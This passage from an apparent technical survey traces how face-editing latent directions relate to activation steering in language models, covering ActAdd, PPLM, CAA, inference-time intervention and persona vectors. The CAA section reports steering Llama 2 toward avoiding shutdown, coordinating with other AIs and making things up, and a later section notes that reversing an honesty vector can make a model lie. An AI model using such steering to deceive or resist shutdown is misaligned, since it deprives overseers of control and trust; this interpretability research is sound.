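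According to Gandikota and colleagues, InstructPix2Pix gave little control over the strength of an edit, or over changes that are hard to put into words. Newer editors may well do better, but researchers are still building sliders to provide this control. *Text Slider* (2025) trains low-rank adapters for continuous control of images and video. *FreeSliders* (2025) needs no training and extends the idea to audio. It also describes Prompt Sliders, which learn one new text embedding per concept and scale its contribution, so the added vector is part of the prompt.

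Researchers have also found directions inside the text-instructed editors. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains a small adapter on a few pictures of scenes with the lights on and off. It then runs the editor with the adapter at strengths +s and −s to extract a direction in the model's predictions that switches the lights on with one sign and off with the other.

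StyleGAN's face directions still have some advantages over all of these methods. Producing an edited face takes one pass through the generator instead of many denoising steps, and α can be measured against a known spread of codes. This suits experiments that need thousands of faces differing by a controlled amount. StyleGAN's directions have competition even for such experiments, since the 2026 study of image-and-text models that rejected GANSpace took its controls from SliderSpace. The recent slider papers cover images in general, so they are better evidence of where research on directions has gone than of how many people still edit faces with StyleGAN.

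## How the idea reached language models

By 2023, several groups were changing what language models wrote by adding vectors to their activations. Face editing uses the same arithmetic, but the groups may not have taken it from there. Researchers in both fields knew that the word vectors for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" come out near "queen", so each field could have developed the idea separately. Citations are the best evidence of borrowing, but they aren't conclusive, because researchers also cite work they found afterwards.

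### What the steering papers cite

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) contains the most direct acknowledgement of face editing. Its method, ActAdd, adds the difference between a model's activations on two prompts (see "Building and applying a steering vector in a language model"). In their discussion of related work, Turner and colleagues write that computer-vision researchers had long steered image generators with vectors. They consider the smile direction the most famous case, citing Larsen and White, and also credit word vectors.

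This passage shows that Turner and colleagues regard the smile vector as a forerunner, but not that they had faces in mind when they first tried ActAdd. The version of the paper that contains it also reports tests on LLaMA-3, a model from 2024, so they revised the paper after the method first appeared. They also describe the smile edit as shifting "activations", although Larsen and White shifted latent codes.

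Their reference list does not include InterFaceGAN or the h-space work by Kwon and colleagues, even though the h-space work came out a year earlier and is the image method most like activation steering.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) cites InterFaceGAN among seven papers it lists for finding concepts in the latent spaces of image generators and using them to edit images. The list also includes Radford's DCGAN paper and Upchurch's Deep Feature Interpolation, which had already added a mean-difference vector to a network's inner activations in 2016.

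However, Zou and colleagues say their approach draws on the view in cognitive neuroscience that thought arises from patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They named their method for finding directions, Linear Artificial Tomography, after brain scanning. Their citation of InterFaceGAN shows that people working on language models knew about it by 2023, but not that anyone took the classifier direction or conditional manipulation from it.

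### Switching units on and off inside a generator

Most face editing changes the latent code that goes into a generator, whereas steering changes a network's activations partway through. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) changed activations inside an image generator. They present their work as following Radford's, which they describe as manipulating latent vectors and observing how the results change.

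They studied PGGAN generators for scenes such as churches, bedrooms and conference rooms. A "unit" here is one channel of a layer, which produces one feature map. To find the units that draw trees, for example, they:

1. generated images, marked the trees with a segmentation network, and looked for units whose feature maps were active in the same places;
2. searched for a small set of units, typically 20 of the 512 in a layer, with the largest effect on trees;
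3. forced those units to zero to remove trees, or to a fixed value k to insert them;
4. measured the effect as the difference in tree pixels between the two.

The third step is what distinguishes causes from correlations. A unit could be active wherever there are trees without doing anything to produce them.

The search in step 2 uses partial changes. If r is a unit's activation, a partial insertion of strength α replaces it with

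(1 − α)r + αk = r + α(k − r)

The right-hand side looks like activation steering, but the added amount depends on r. At α = 1 the unit always ends up at k, whatever its original value. A steering vector adds the same amount to every activation, so the result still depends on the original value.

Switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared, and windows in bedrooms were just as hard to remove. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned which objects are optional in a scene. Insertion also depended on the surroundings. The same 20 door units produced doors of different sizes and styles to suit different buildings but none in the sky or on trees, evidently because later layers can cancel a change made in an earlier one.

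They also found 20 units that caused visible defects in generated images. Identifying them took a person about ten minutes. Switching these units off lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower scores mean more realistic images), while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired image more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time. So a fixed change to a network's activations could improve its output across many images, without changing the latent code or training the network further.

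The documented connection from "GAN Dissection" to language models is weaker. Turner and colleagues don't cite it, and Zou and colleagues cite two later papers by Bau instead. But Bau also co-authored a study, led by Kenneth Li, that changed the moves of a network trained on the board game Othello by editing its activations. Li then led the work on inference-time intervention, a steering method for making language models more truthful. This connects Bau to the early work on steering, but it isn't evidence that Li got the method from image generators.

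### Following a classifier's gradient in GPT-2

The best-documented transfer from images to text came in 2019 and didn't involve a latent direction. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) adapted Plug & Play Generative Networks, an image generation method that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2017. Dathathri and colleagues say in their introduction that they based PPLM on this method, and that its sampling procedure inspired theirs. Turner and colleagues in turn call PPLM an early antecedent of their own work, so the two papers together document a complete route from image generation to activation steering.

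The method combines an ordinary language model, which gives the probability p(x) of a text x, with a small attribute model, which gives the probability p(a|x) that the text has an attribute a. By Bayes' rule,

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

so text with the attribute should score well on both. Dathathri and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, with 345 million parameters. The attribute model was either a list of words about a topic or a single-layer classifier for sentiment.

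GPT-2 writes one token at a time. For every earlier token, each layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, which later tokens use to draw information from it. PPLM changes these stored activations, H, before choosing each new token:

1. Run GPT-2 on the text so far and use the attribute model to estimate p(a|x).
2. Work out which change to H would raise that probability fastest, and take a small step in that direction. Repeat this three to ten times.
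3. Recalculate the probabilities of the next token from the changed activations, and draw a token.

If ΔH is the total change so far and g is the gradient of log p(a|H + ΔH), each step in its basic form is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

where α is the size of the step and γ controls how far the length of the gradient matters. Left unchecked, these steps soon produce unrealistic text, much as a face breaks down when its code moves too far. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalise changes to GPT-2's next-token probabilities, and also blend the new probabilities with the original ones.

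It is easy to see how this relates to a fixed direction. Suppose that the attribute model were a linear classifier applied directly to the activation h that the method changes:

p(a|h) = σ(wᵀh + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

The gradient of log p(a|h) is then

(1 − σ(wᵀh + b)) · w

This gradient points along w for every h. With γ = 1, every step would add α times the unit vector along w, which is InterFaceGAN's classifier direction. In PPLM, the gradient passes back through the transformer's layers, so its direction depends on the text. PPLM therefore gets a vector suited to each token, but it needs several extra passes through the model for each one.

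To find out how much the activation changes contributed, Dathathri and colleagues also generated several texts and kept the one the attribute model scored highest. The table gives the percentage of texts that human judges thought had the right topic or sentiment, and the average fluency on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Method | Right topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
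| GPT-2, one sample | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Changed activations, one sample | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Changed activations, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, changing the activations produced nearly all of the effect. For sentiment, it did no better than choosing the best of several ordinary samples, and it made the text much less fluent. The difference makes sense because GPT-2 often writes something positive or negative by chance but rarely writes about space or religion. Combining the two techniques worked best. Scores from a separate sentiment classifier, trained on different reviews, put the methods in nearly the same order but with smaller gaps, from 52.2% for one ordinary sample to 78.8% for the full method.

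Changing activations also had an advantage over changing the output directly. Weighted decoding changes the output by raising the probabilities of a list of desired words at the end of the computation. Judges found its texts on topic 35.7% of the time, compared with 47.8% for PPLM. Dathathri and colleagues point out that weighted decoding can't make related words outside the list more likely, whereas PPLM can. In one PPLM example about science, the words "question" and "philosophers" appeared before any word on the list did.

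### A code for every sentence

The term "steering vector" comes from Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, whom Turner and colleagues cite for it. They wanted a single vector that would make an unmodified GPT-2 write a particular sentence. For a sentence with tokens x₁, x₂, …, they used gradient descent to solve

maximise over z: Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens, z)

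where the model adds z to its activations at a chosen layer. This is inversion by optimisation, with a sentence in place of a photograph.

Inversion worked much better for text than for photographs. Adding 768 numbers at layer 6 or 7 of GPT-2's 12 layers made the model reproduce test sentences almost perfectly. The results depended heavily on where the numbers were added, as this table of BLEU scores shows. BLEU measures overlap with the target sentence, and a perfect match scores 100.

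| Where the model adds the vector, at every token | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings, before the first layer | 33.99 |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward step | 100.0 |
| Just before the final conversion to word scores | 6.72 |

The final conversion explains the last row. It multiplies the activation h by a matrix U, and U(h + z) = Uh + Uz. The vector therefore adds the same Uz to the word scores at every position, so it can make some words more likely throughout but can't put them in order. A vector added at layer 6 passes through more layers, so its effect can differ from one position to the next.

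Sentences could be recovered perfectly even from vectors that don't store meaning in an organised way, because each vector has room for the full text. Subramani and colleagues calculated that a vector takes up 1,536 bytes, while a 128-word sentence takes only about 896 bytes as plain text. They tested this possibility by trying to recover random strings of tokens, which worked less well than recovering real sentences. This suggests that recovery depends partly on the patterns of language GPT-2 has learned.

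Their experiment on sentiment is closer to face editing. They found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from restaurant and business reviews, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. They then added a multiple λ of the difference to the vector of a new sentence. This is Larsen's method, except that the vectors come from optimisation instead of an encoder. At λ = 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". When steered from positive to negative, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive nonsense about bitterness at λ = 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at λ = 2.

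Neither sentence changed at λ = 1, even though this moves a vector by the average gap between the two sets. Unlike a face, which changes gradually as its code moves, a sentence changes only when at least one token does. Subramani and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so an edit has no effect until it is strong enough to make a different token the most probable. They also observed that every vector within some region around a sentence's vector produces the same sentence.

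The results on sentiment were about as good as those of an autoencoder trained for the task, but clearly behind the best specialised systems. Subramani and colleagues present their work as an alternative to such text autoencoders and don't discuss image generators, so its resemblance to Larsen's method is better explained by a common source than by borrowing. Several text systems used variational autoencoders, the same kind of model that Larsen had joined to a GAN, and averaging and subtracting codes is a natural thing to try whether they represent sentences or faces.

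### From a maze to GPT-2-XL

ActAdd came directly out of work on a network that solved mazes. Zou and colleagues describe ActAdd as the culmination of four blog posts from 2023, three of which are about the maze solver. According to the title of one of those three, adding a "top-right vector" sends the maze solver towards the top-right corner. The fourth post applies the same operation to GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2.

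The maze solver is a policy network, which chooses moves instead of generating images or text, so editing its activations changes what it does. The link to language models is clear because all five people who wrote the maze posts also co-wrote the ActAdd paper, which has seven authors. In that paper, Turner and colleagues cite both the maze work and Subramani's results as reasons to expect the middle layers to work best.

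According to the list of contributions, Gavin Leech did the literature review and wrote the main text from an earlier one. He was not an author of the posts, so the comparison with Larsen and White's work on the smile vector may have been added after the method already worked. This is plausible but not certain, because the posts themselves could have mentioned faces.

### Word vectors and linear probes

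The other route led from word vectors to language models without involving images, and it began before the work on faces. Radford and colleagues tried word arithmetic on the codes of a GAN in 2015, and White introduced visual analogies with the example of "king" and "queen". So even if Turner and colleagues had taken ActAdd from the smile vector, the idea of subtracting one vector from another would still have come from research on language.

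In 2016 Bolukbasi and co-authors studied biases in word vectors. Their title, *Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker? Debiasing word embeddings*, is an analogy of the same form as the one about kings and queens. Zou and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that word vectors pick up gender biases from text. White found a similar problem when removing a smile made faces more masculine. In both cases, the model learned an unintended association from its training data.

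One way to remove an unwanted property is to delete a vector's component along the direction that represents it. If n is a unit vector for the property, the change is

h → h − (nᵀh)n

After this projection, nᵀh is zero for every input. InterFaceGAN's conditional manipulation applies the same projection to the edit direction rather than to the latent codes. Projecting the codes would put every face on the gender boundary.

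Steering a language model this way requires a direction in its activations. Researchers often get one from a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property of the input from one layer's activations. InterFaceGAN's support vector machine is also a linear classifier, applied to latent codes. A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information it detects, so a good probe doesn't guarantee a good steering vector. Elazar and co-authors (2021) tested whether models use this information by projecting out the directions that probes had found. Zou and colleagues report that this could reduce a model's performance on selected tasks, which suggests that the model had been using those directions.

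Turner and colleagues rely on this line of research to explain why steering should work. They hypothesize that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, and that each direction stays roughly the same across many inputs. Without needing evidence from faces, they support this hypothesis with research on linear probes, and argue that steering is stronger evidence because it changes what the model writes.

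The two lines of research were never fully separate. Zou and colleagues trace the search for concept directions largely to work on vision models, including 2018 work by Been Kim and co-authors on "concept activation vectors". Alec Radford worked on both image and language models. After the DCGAN paper, he led a 2017 study that found a single neuron tracking sentiment in a language model trained on reviews, and he was the first author of the GPT-2 paper.

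### How much came from image generation

Image generation contributed most clearly to the practice of changing a network's activations while it runs. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged that they took the procedure for PPLM from an image method. But PPLM's vectors came from a classifier's gradient and changed at every token, so it is not the source of the fixed vector used in activation steering. The documented predecessors of the fixed vector are Subramani's sentiment vectors and the top-right vector in the maze.

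Li's team developed a similar method, inference-time intervention, by a different route, and Turner and colleagues say it did so independently. The method uses linear probes to find where a model's activations differ between true and false statements, then adds vectors there. This is the strongest evidence against a single origin, and activation steering would probably exist even without the work on face editing.

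White expected attribute vectors to be used beyond images, but his example was chemistry, where a vector might make a molecule more soluble. Success with faces was also a poor guide to language models. A GAN is trained on codes drawn from all over a Gaussian distribution, so the generator can usually handle a moderately edited code. A language model's training only includes the activations that text produces. When Subramani and colleagues drew 24 random vectors with the same mean and variance in each dimension as their sentence vectors, only five produced complete sentences. Turner and colleagues write that they were surprised that activations from separate prompts could be combined at all, since nobody had trained the model for it.

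## Building and applying a steering vector in a language model

Steering a language model takes the same four steps as editing a face, though the third and fourth involve some new choices.

| Step | Editing a face | Steering a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect examples | Faces with and without the attribute | Texts with and without the property |
| 2. Compute a vector | Mean difference of codes, or a classifier direction | Mean difference of activations, a principal component or a probe's direction |
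| 3. Choose the settings | Strength, latent space and StyleGAN layers | Strength, layer and token positions |
| 4. Add and generate | One addition, then one image | An addition while the model writes, one token at a time |

Building and applying a steering vector requires access to the model's inner activations. Turner and colleagues note that companies offering a model only through an online interface generally don't give users this access, so researchers mostly work with models they can download.

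### ActAdd: a vector from two prompts

ActAdd, the method of Turner and colleagues, needs only two short prompts. One expresses the property to strengthen, and the other expresses its opposite or nothing in particular. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Add spaces to the end of the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream as it enters layer l. This gives one activation for every token position, h₊ for the first prompt and h₋ for the second.
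3. Subtract position by position: h_A = h₊ − h₋.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as layer l, add c·h_A to the activations from the first position onwards, and let the remaining layers continue as usual.

If the prompts have several tokens, the steering vector consists of one vector for each token position. ActAdd doesn't average over examples, so it resembles Radford's face arithmetic with one face per concept, which gave unstable results. But trying another pair of prompts takes little effort, and Turner and colleagues found most of their published pairs within minutes.

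In their main example, they subtract the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings" and add the result to GPT-2-XL's activations. Without steering, about 2% of completions contained a wedding-related word such as "bride" or "married". With the vector added at the best layer, more than 90% did. The completions were 40 tokens long, so if each token had the same independent chance of being a wedding word, a chance of about 1 in 18 would be enough for 90% of completions to contain one. The opening, "I went up to my friend and said", could also easily lead to talk of a wedding. On a range of other topics, steering raised the share of relevant completions by 5 to 20 percentage points, except for art.

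A second test measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts a text, on sentences written by people. The wedding vector multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on sentences about weddings and by 0.994 on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead multiplied it by 0.890 on wedding sentences and by 1.132 on the others. The vector therefore improved prediction on wedding sentences about as much as the word did, without worsening prediction on the others.

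Turner and colleagues also used "love" minus "hate" to make OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, write less toxic text. An automatic toxicity score fell about a sixth, from 0.134 to 0.112, while disfluency (the text's perplexity under another language model) rose from 8.9 to 13.8. The newer LLaMA-3 scored 0.114 for toxicity without steering, about the same as OPT with it. Steering lowered LLaMA-3's toxicity to 0.108 and raised its disfluency from 6.3 to 6.7.

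Unsteered OPT is a fairer comparison than the prompting baseline that the paper also lists for OPT, which has a toxicity of 0.200 and a disfluency of 54.3. Steering looks far better than prompting against that baseline, but the baseline comes from another research group, which sampled from all possible tokens. Turner and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens, which together made up 30% of the probability, and this alone makes text more fluent.

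Adding the vector for "love" without subtracting the one for "hate" did not make GPT-2-XL's output more loving. The vectors for love and praise still worked on Llama-13B, but those for anger and for making the model write that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome did not.

### Averages over many pairs

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds. Their method, CAA, uses multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. For example, a question might ask whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They run the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter at the end, and record the activation a_L at the letter, in layer L. The steering vector is

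v = average over the questions of [a_L(question, target letter) − a_L(question, other letter)]

This mean-difference vector is cleaner than those Larsen could get from photographs. The two texts in a pair are identical up to the last letter, so most of the question's contribution cancels out. White's pairs of photographs and blurred copies had the same advantage.

The letters themselves can still cause trouble. Let D be the activation for "A" minus the activation for "B", apart from any difference in behaviour. If "A" is the target answer in a fraction p of the questions, those pairs contribute +D and the rest contribute −D, so the average contains

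pD − (1 − p)D = (2p − 1)D

If "A" is the target answer in 60% of the questions, the vector contains 0.2D, which pushes the model towards answering "A" regardless of the question. Making "A" the target in half of the questions removes this term, just as balancing men and women removed the male vector from White's smile vector.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, a conversational model from Meta. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter version assigned to the target answer, over 50 new questions for each behaviour.

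| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Making things up | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Avoiding shutdown or change | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusing requests | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

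Adding the vector raised the probability for every behaviour except sycophancy. The vectors also affected open-ended answers, although they were derived from single answer letters. When GPT-4 rated the 7-billion-parameter version's answers, the average score for preferring immediate rewards rose from 1.65 to 4.38. The score for refusing stayed at 4.62, so a vector that changes multiple-choice answers doesn't always change what the model writes.

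Computing a CAA vector took less than five minutes on one graphics card, while training the model on 1,000 of the same questions took ten minutes on two cards.

### Mean-centring: when there is no opposite

Both methods need a contrast, and some properties have no obvious opposite. A fantasy story isn't the reverse of anything in particular. Someone with only a collection of fantasy stories might average their activations and add the result, but this works badly because a language model's activations don't centre on zero. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, describe an activation x as

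x = af + b + noise

where f is the direction for the property, a is its amount in that text, and b is an offset that all text shares. The noise averages out over many texts, but b doesn't. Their remedy is to subtract the average activation of general text, which is roughly b.

For example, suppose the wanted direction is (0, 1), the target texts average (10, 2) and general text averages (10, 0). The raw mean has a cosine with the wanted direction of

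2/√(10² + 2²) ≈ 0.20

so moving an activation 2 units the right way also moves it 10 units along the offset. Subtracting the general average gives (0, 2), with a cosine of 1.

Jorgensen and colleagues computed vectors for three genres in GPT-2-XL and listed the words closest to each. Without centring, the top five were the same for fantasy, science fiction and sport: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, fantasy gave "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", while sport gave "victorious" and "triumph".

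They also tested vectors meant to make GPT-J perform a task, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into French. At layer 15, centring raised the average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. It didn't help at every layer, and the size of the offset didn't predict which layers would benefit.

Subtracting one average from another cancels the offset b, since both contain it. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that ActAdd benefits from this, which would explain why "love" failed on its own. A face generator's Z space doesn't have this problem because its average code is zero, but StyleSpace does, and Wu and colleagues also subtracted an average there.

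### Principal components of the differences

Zou and colleagues also start with paired texts, but they usually apply PCA to the differences in activations instead of averaging them. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), they insert each text into a template question about how much of a concept, such as honesty, it contains. They then take the difference between the two activations in each pair and call the first principal component of these differences the reading vector. *GANSpace* also used PCA, but on random codes, whereas Zou and colleagues choose their pairs so that the concept should be the main thing that varies.

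PCA normally subtracts the mean first, which would remove the difference that the pairs share. In one version of the method, Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference, so the mean is close to zero and the shared difference shows up as variation.

PCA can still give a different direction from the average. Suppose the wanted difference is (0, 2), and unrelated variation adds a variance of 9 to the first component and 1 to the second. After the sign changes, the second component has a total variance of 1 + 2² = 5, which is less than 9, so PCA returns (1, 0), perpendicular to the wanted direction. The average difference over enough pairs approaches (0, 2). If the wanted difference were (0, 4), the second component would have a variance of 17 and PCA would find the right direction.

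PCA needs pairs of texts in which the concept outweighs other differences. Zou and colleagues found that it worked better when the two texts were otherwise alike. Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work in which PCA and averaging gave similar vectors. PCA also doesn't determine the vector's sign, so someone has to check which direction means "honest". According to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), adding the vector with the right sign can make a model more honest, and subtracting it can make the model lie.

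### Probe directions against mean differences

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) add vectors to attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. Each layer has many heads, which work in parallel and carry information between token positions. Li and colleagues wanted to make LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions.

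They ran the model on 5,918 pairs of a question and a true or false answer, and trained a linear probe on each head's activation at the last token. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model writes each token, the method changes the activation x of each chosen head to

x + ασθ

where θ is a unit vector pointing towards truth, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is the strength. The added amount never varies, so it can become a permanent part of the model's weights and cost nothing extra to run.

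One candidate for θ is the probe's weight vector, the counterpart of InterFaceGAN's classifier direction. The other is the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. Li and colleagues compared the two, using the best α for each. They scored each direction by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always declining to answer. The last column (KL divergence) shows how much steering changes the next-token probabilities on ordinary text.

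| Direction | Best α | Truthful × informative | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

Steering with the mean difference raised the score by 11.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the probe's direction, although both methods used the probe to select heads. The mean difference also changed the model's other predictions more. A larger α scored worse with the probe's direction, so a stronger edit wouldn't have closed the gap. The mean difference's score had a standard deviation of about 5 points over five runs, so the result is less certain than it appears in the table.

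*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) also reports that a method based on mean differences identifies truth directions better than other linear probes. Pahde and colleagues found the same advantage in image classifiers, probably for the same reason. A probe may give weight to components that help it separate the groups but don't produce the property (see "Finding a direction with a classifier: InterFaceGAN"). The evidence covers only a few properties, mainly truth, but all of it supports using probes to choose where to steer and mean differences to choose the direction.

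With an instruction-following version of LLaMA called Alpaca, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. But when Li and colleagues gave each method only 5% of the questions to learn from, steering LLaMA-7B scored 43.5%, lower than the 49.5% from putting worked examples in its prompt. Using both scored 51.4%.

### Choosing a layer

In StyleGAN, the best layers to edit depend on the attribute. Pose is best edited in the first few layers and age in later ones. In Llama 2, steering worked best at about the same depth for all seven behaviours Panickssery tested. The best layer was at or near layer 13 of 32 in the smaller model, and usually layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger one.

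Two other observations help explain this. Activations for refusing and complying first separated into visible groups at layer 10 of the smaller model, so earlier layers may not yet represent the behaviour clearly. When Panickssery and colleagues added the layer-13 vector at other layers, its effect dropped sharply around layer 17, possibly because the model had already used the information by then.

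Turner and colleagues write that middle layers work best, but in GPT-2-XL their wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of 48. A vector for conspiracy theories, a topic they consider more abstract, worked better at layer 23. It's therefore safer to try every layer, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) does in models with up to 70 billion parameters.

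These searches may miss the best layer. Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiplier at every layer, then tuned the multiplier only at the layer that did best. But activations generally grow longer from layer to layer, and a layer that does badly at one strength might do well at another.

### Choosing token positions

A face has one latent code, or one for each layer, but a language model has a separate activation at every token. Someone who steers a model therefore has to decide which tokens to take the vector from and which to add it to. The four methods make different choices:

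| Method | Activations used for the vector | Where the vector goes | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | Every position of two prompts | The first positions of the user's prompt | Usually 3 to 20 |
| CAA | The answer letter | Every position after the prompt | Usually −1 or 1 |
| Mean-centring | All positions in a set of texts | The final position | 60 in GPT-2 Small, 3 in Llama 2 7B |
| Inference-time intervention | The last token of each answer | 48 heads, for every new token | 15 to 20 standard deviations |

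The strengths aren't comparable because they multiply vectors of different lengths.

Turner and colleagues found that adding the vector at later positions of the prompt had a stronger effect, but adding it at the last position reliably broke the syntax. Jorgensen's method uses the final position, however, so this problem may be specific to ActAdd. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that steering every new token limits how strong the edit can be before the text gets worse. They suggest that steering fewer positions might allow a larger effect for the same loss of quality.

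### Choosing a strength without a known distribution

In a face generator's Z space, an edit of α = 5 always means five standard deviations. A language model's activations have no prescribed distribution. They are offset from zero, vary more in some directions than in others, and have a typical length that changes with the layer. The scale of an edit therefore has to be based on measurements of the activations, such as Li's σ.

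Steering edits can be much larger than face edits, relative to what they change. A face edit of 5 units is less than a quarter of the latent code's length of 22.6. Turner's "anger" minus "calm" vector works at c = 10, where it is nearly ten times as long as the activation it changes. Each layer rescales its input before using it, so by Turner and colleagues' estimate, about 90% of the rescaled activation comes from the vector.

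GPT-2-XL still wrote readable, angry text, and adding a random vector of the same length left its output about as coherent as usual. One likely reason is that ActAdd changes only a few positions, so the model can still draw on the others. Li's edits are also far outside the usual range, at 15 to 20 standard deviations, but each affects a single attention head. Li and colleagues argue that disturbing one head hardly affects fluency or knowledge, while shifting many heads consistently can change how truthful the answers are.

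Steering too strongly makes the output worse. At c = 100, a wedding vector produced broken sentences full of the word "wedding". Li's score also rose and then fell as α increased, partly because the model answered "I have no comment" more often.

### Generating text and inspecting it

A face edit ends when the generator has drawn the image. A language model adds each token it writes to its input, so steering also affects later tokens indirectly, through the text already written. If the vector makes the model write "bride", the next token depends on both the vector and that word, and an unsteered model continuing from the same word would probably stay on the subject too. This can make a weak vector look strong. It can also make a small error worse, because the model continues from its own broken sentence.

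The effect of steering is also harder to check in text than in images. An editor can line up ten versions of a face, edited at increasing strengths, and see in seconds that the person has aged or gained glasses. Ten paragraphs take longer to read, and two samples at the same strength may differ by chance more than samples at different strengths. Researchers therefore count words or use another model to score the text. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer, then compared a sample of its ratings with their own.

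There are two partial substitutes for a picture. Jorgensen's lists of nearby words show roughly what a vector represents before anyone generates text. Panickssery and colleagues also coloured each token according to the cosine between its activation and the steering vector. The phrase "I cannot help" scored high for refusal, while a description of hacking a friend's account scored low. White had used the smile vector as a classifier in much the same way. (For tests of whether steering is reliable, see "Checking whether a steering vector works".)

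### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and co-authors at Anthropic extended CAA to character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a persona vector needs only a plain-language description of the trait, from which an automatic procedure obtains the activations. This removes most of the manual work from the first step, as *StyleCLIP* did for faces by replacing labelled photographs with a phrase.

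The textbook describes two uses of the vector besides steering. The first is monitoring a model by measuring how far its activations point along the vector. The second is adding the vector while training the model on new data, which can prevent the model from acquiring the trait.

Adding a trait's vector during training can prevent the model from learning the trait. Suppose that fitting the new data requires activations to move 2 units towards sycophancy. Without the vector, training changes the weights until they produce that shift. If the vector supplies the 2 units, the weights don't have to change to produce them, and the shift disappears when the vector is removed after training.

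Persona vectors still need tuning by hand. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) chose a layer and strength for each model and trait that kept the text coherent. In OLMo-3-7B, the vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness were added at layer 16 with a strength of 0.5, while the humour vector needed layer 20 and a strength of 0.3. The suitable strength can also change as a model trains. Early versions of another model, Apertus, became incoherent with the evil vector at 0.5, so the researchers used 0.2 for those and 0.5 for later ones.

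*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of downloadable models, found that some pairs of persona vectors produce the expected mixture when added together, but others make the behaviour collapse. It also found that the usual contrasting prompts weren't enough to recover the evil vector in some models. A likely reason is that a model with strong safety training won't write the evil examples, which leaves nothing to contrast.

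### Steering a few dimensions

CAA changes every number in an activation, typically thousands of them. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes at most 100 across the whole model. The reasoning resembles that of Wu and colleagues, who edited single StyleSpace channels because each tended to control one thing. Turner and colleagues had already seen a hint in GPT-2-XL that changing only some of the numbers can work. On one prompt, adding the first 1,120 numbers of the wedding vector produced more wedding words than adding all 1,600.

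Feng and colleagues first tested steering on a single attention head in Llama 2 7B, using a set of yes-or-no questions. The model answered 70.52% of them correctly without steering and 71.56% when Li's method steered the whole head. Changing only one of the head's 128 numbers raised accuracy to 74.53%, while changing some of the others made the model worse. They chose the best result from about 32 of these numbers, so part of the improvement may be luck.

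Their full method, AUSteer, chooses the numbers by counting:

1. Collect pairs of good and bad answers, and record each number xᵢ for both.
2. Find the share of pairs in which xᵢ is higher for the good answer, and the share in which it is lower. The larger share is the number's score.
3. Keep the numbers with the highest scores, up to 100.
4. While the model runs, replace each chosen xᵢ with xᵢ + γᵢxᵢ. Here γᵢ is α times the score, with a minus sign if xᵢ is usually lower for good answers.

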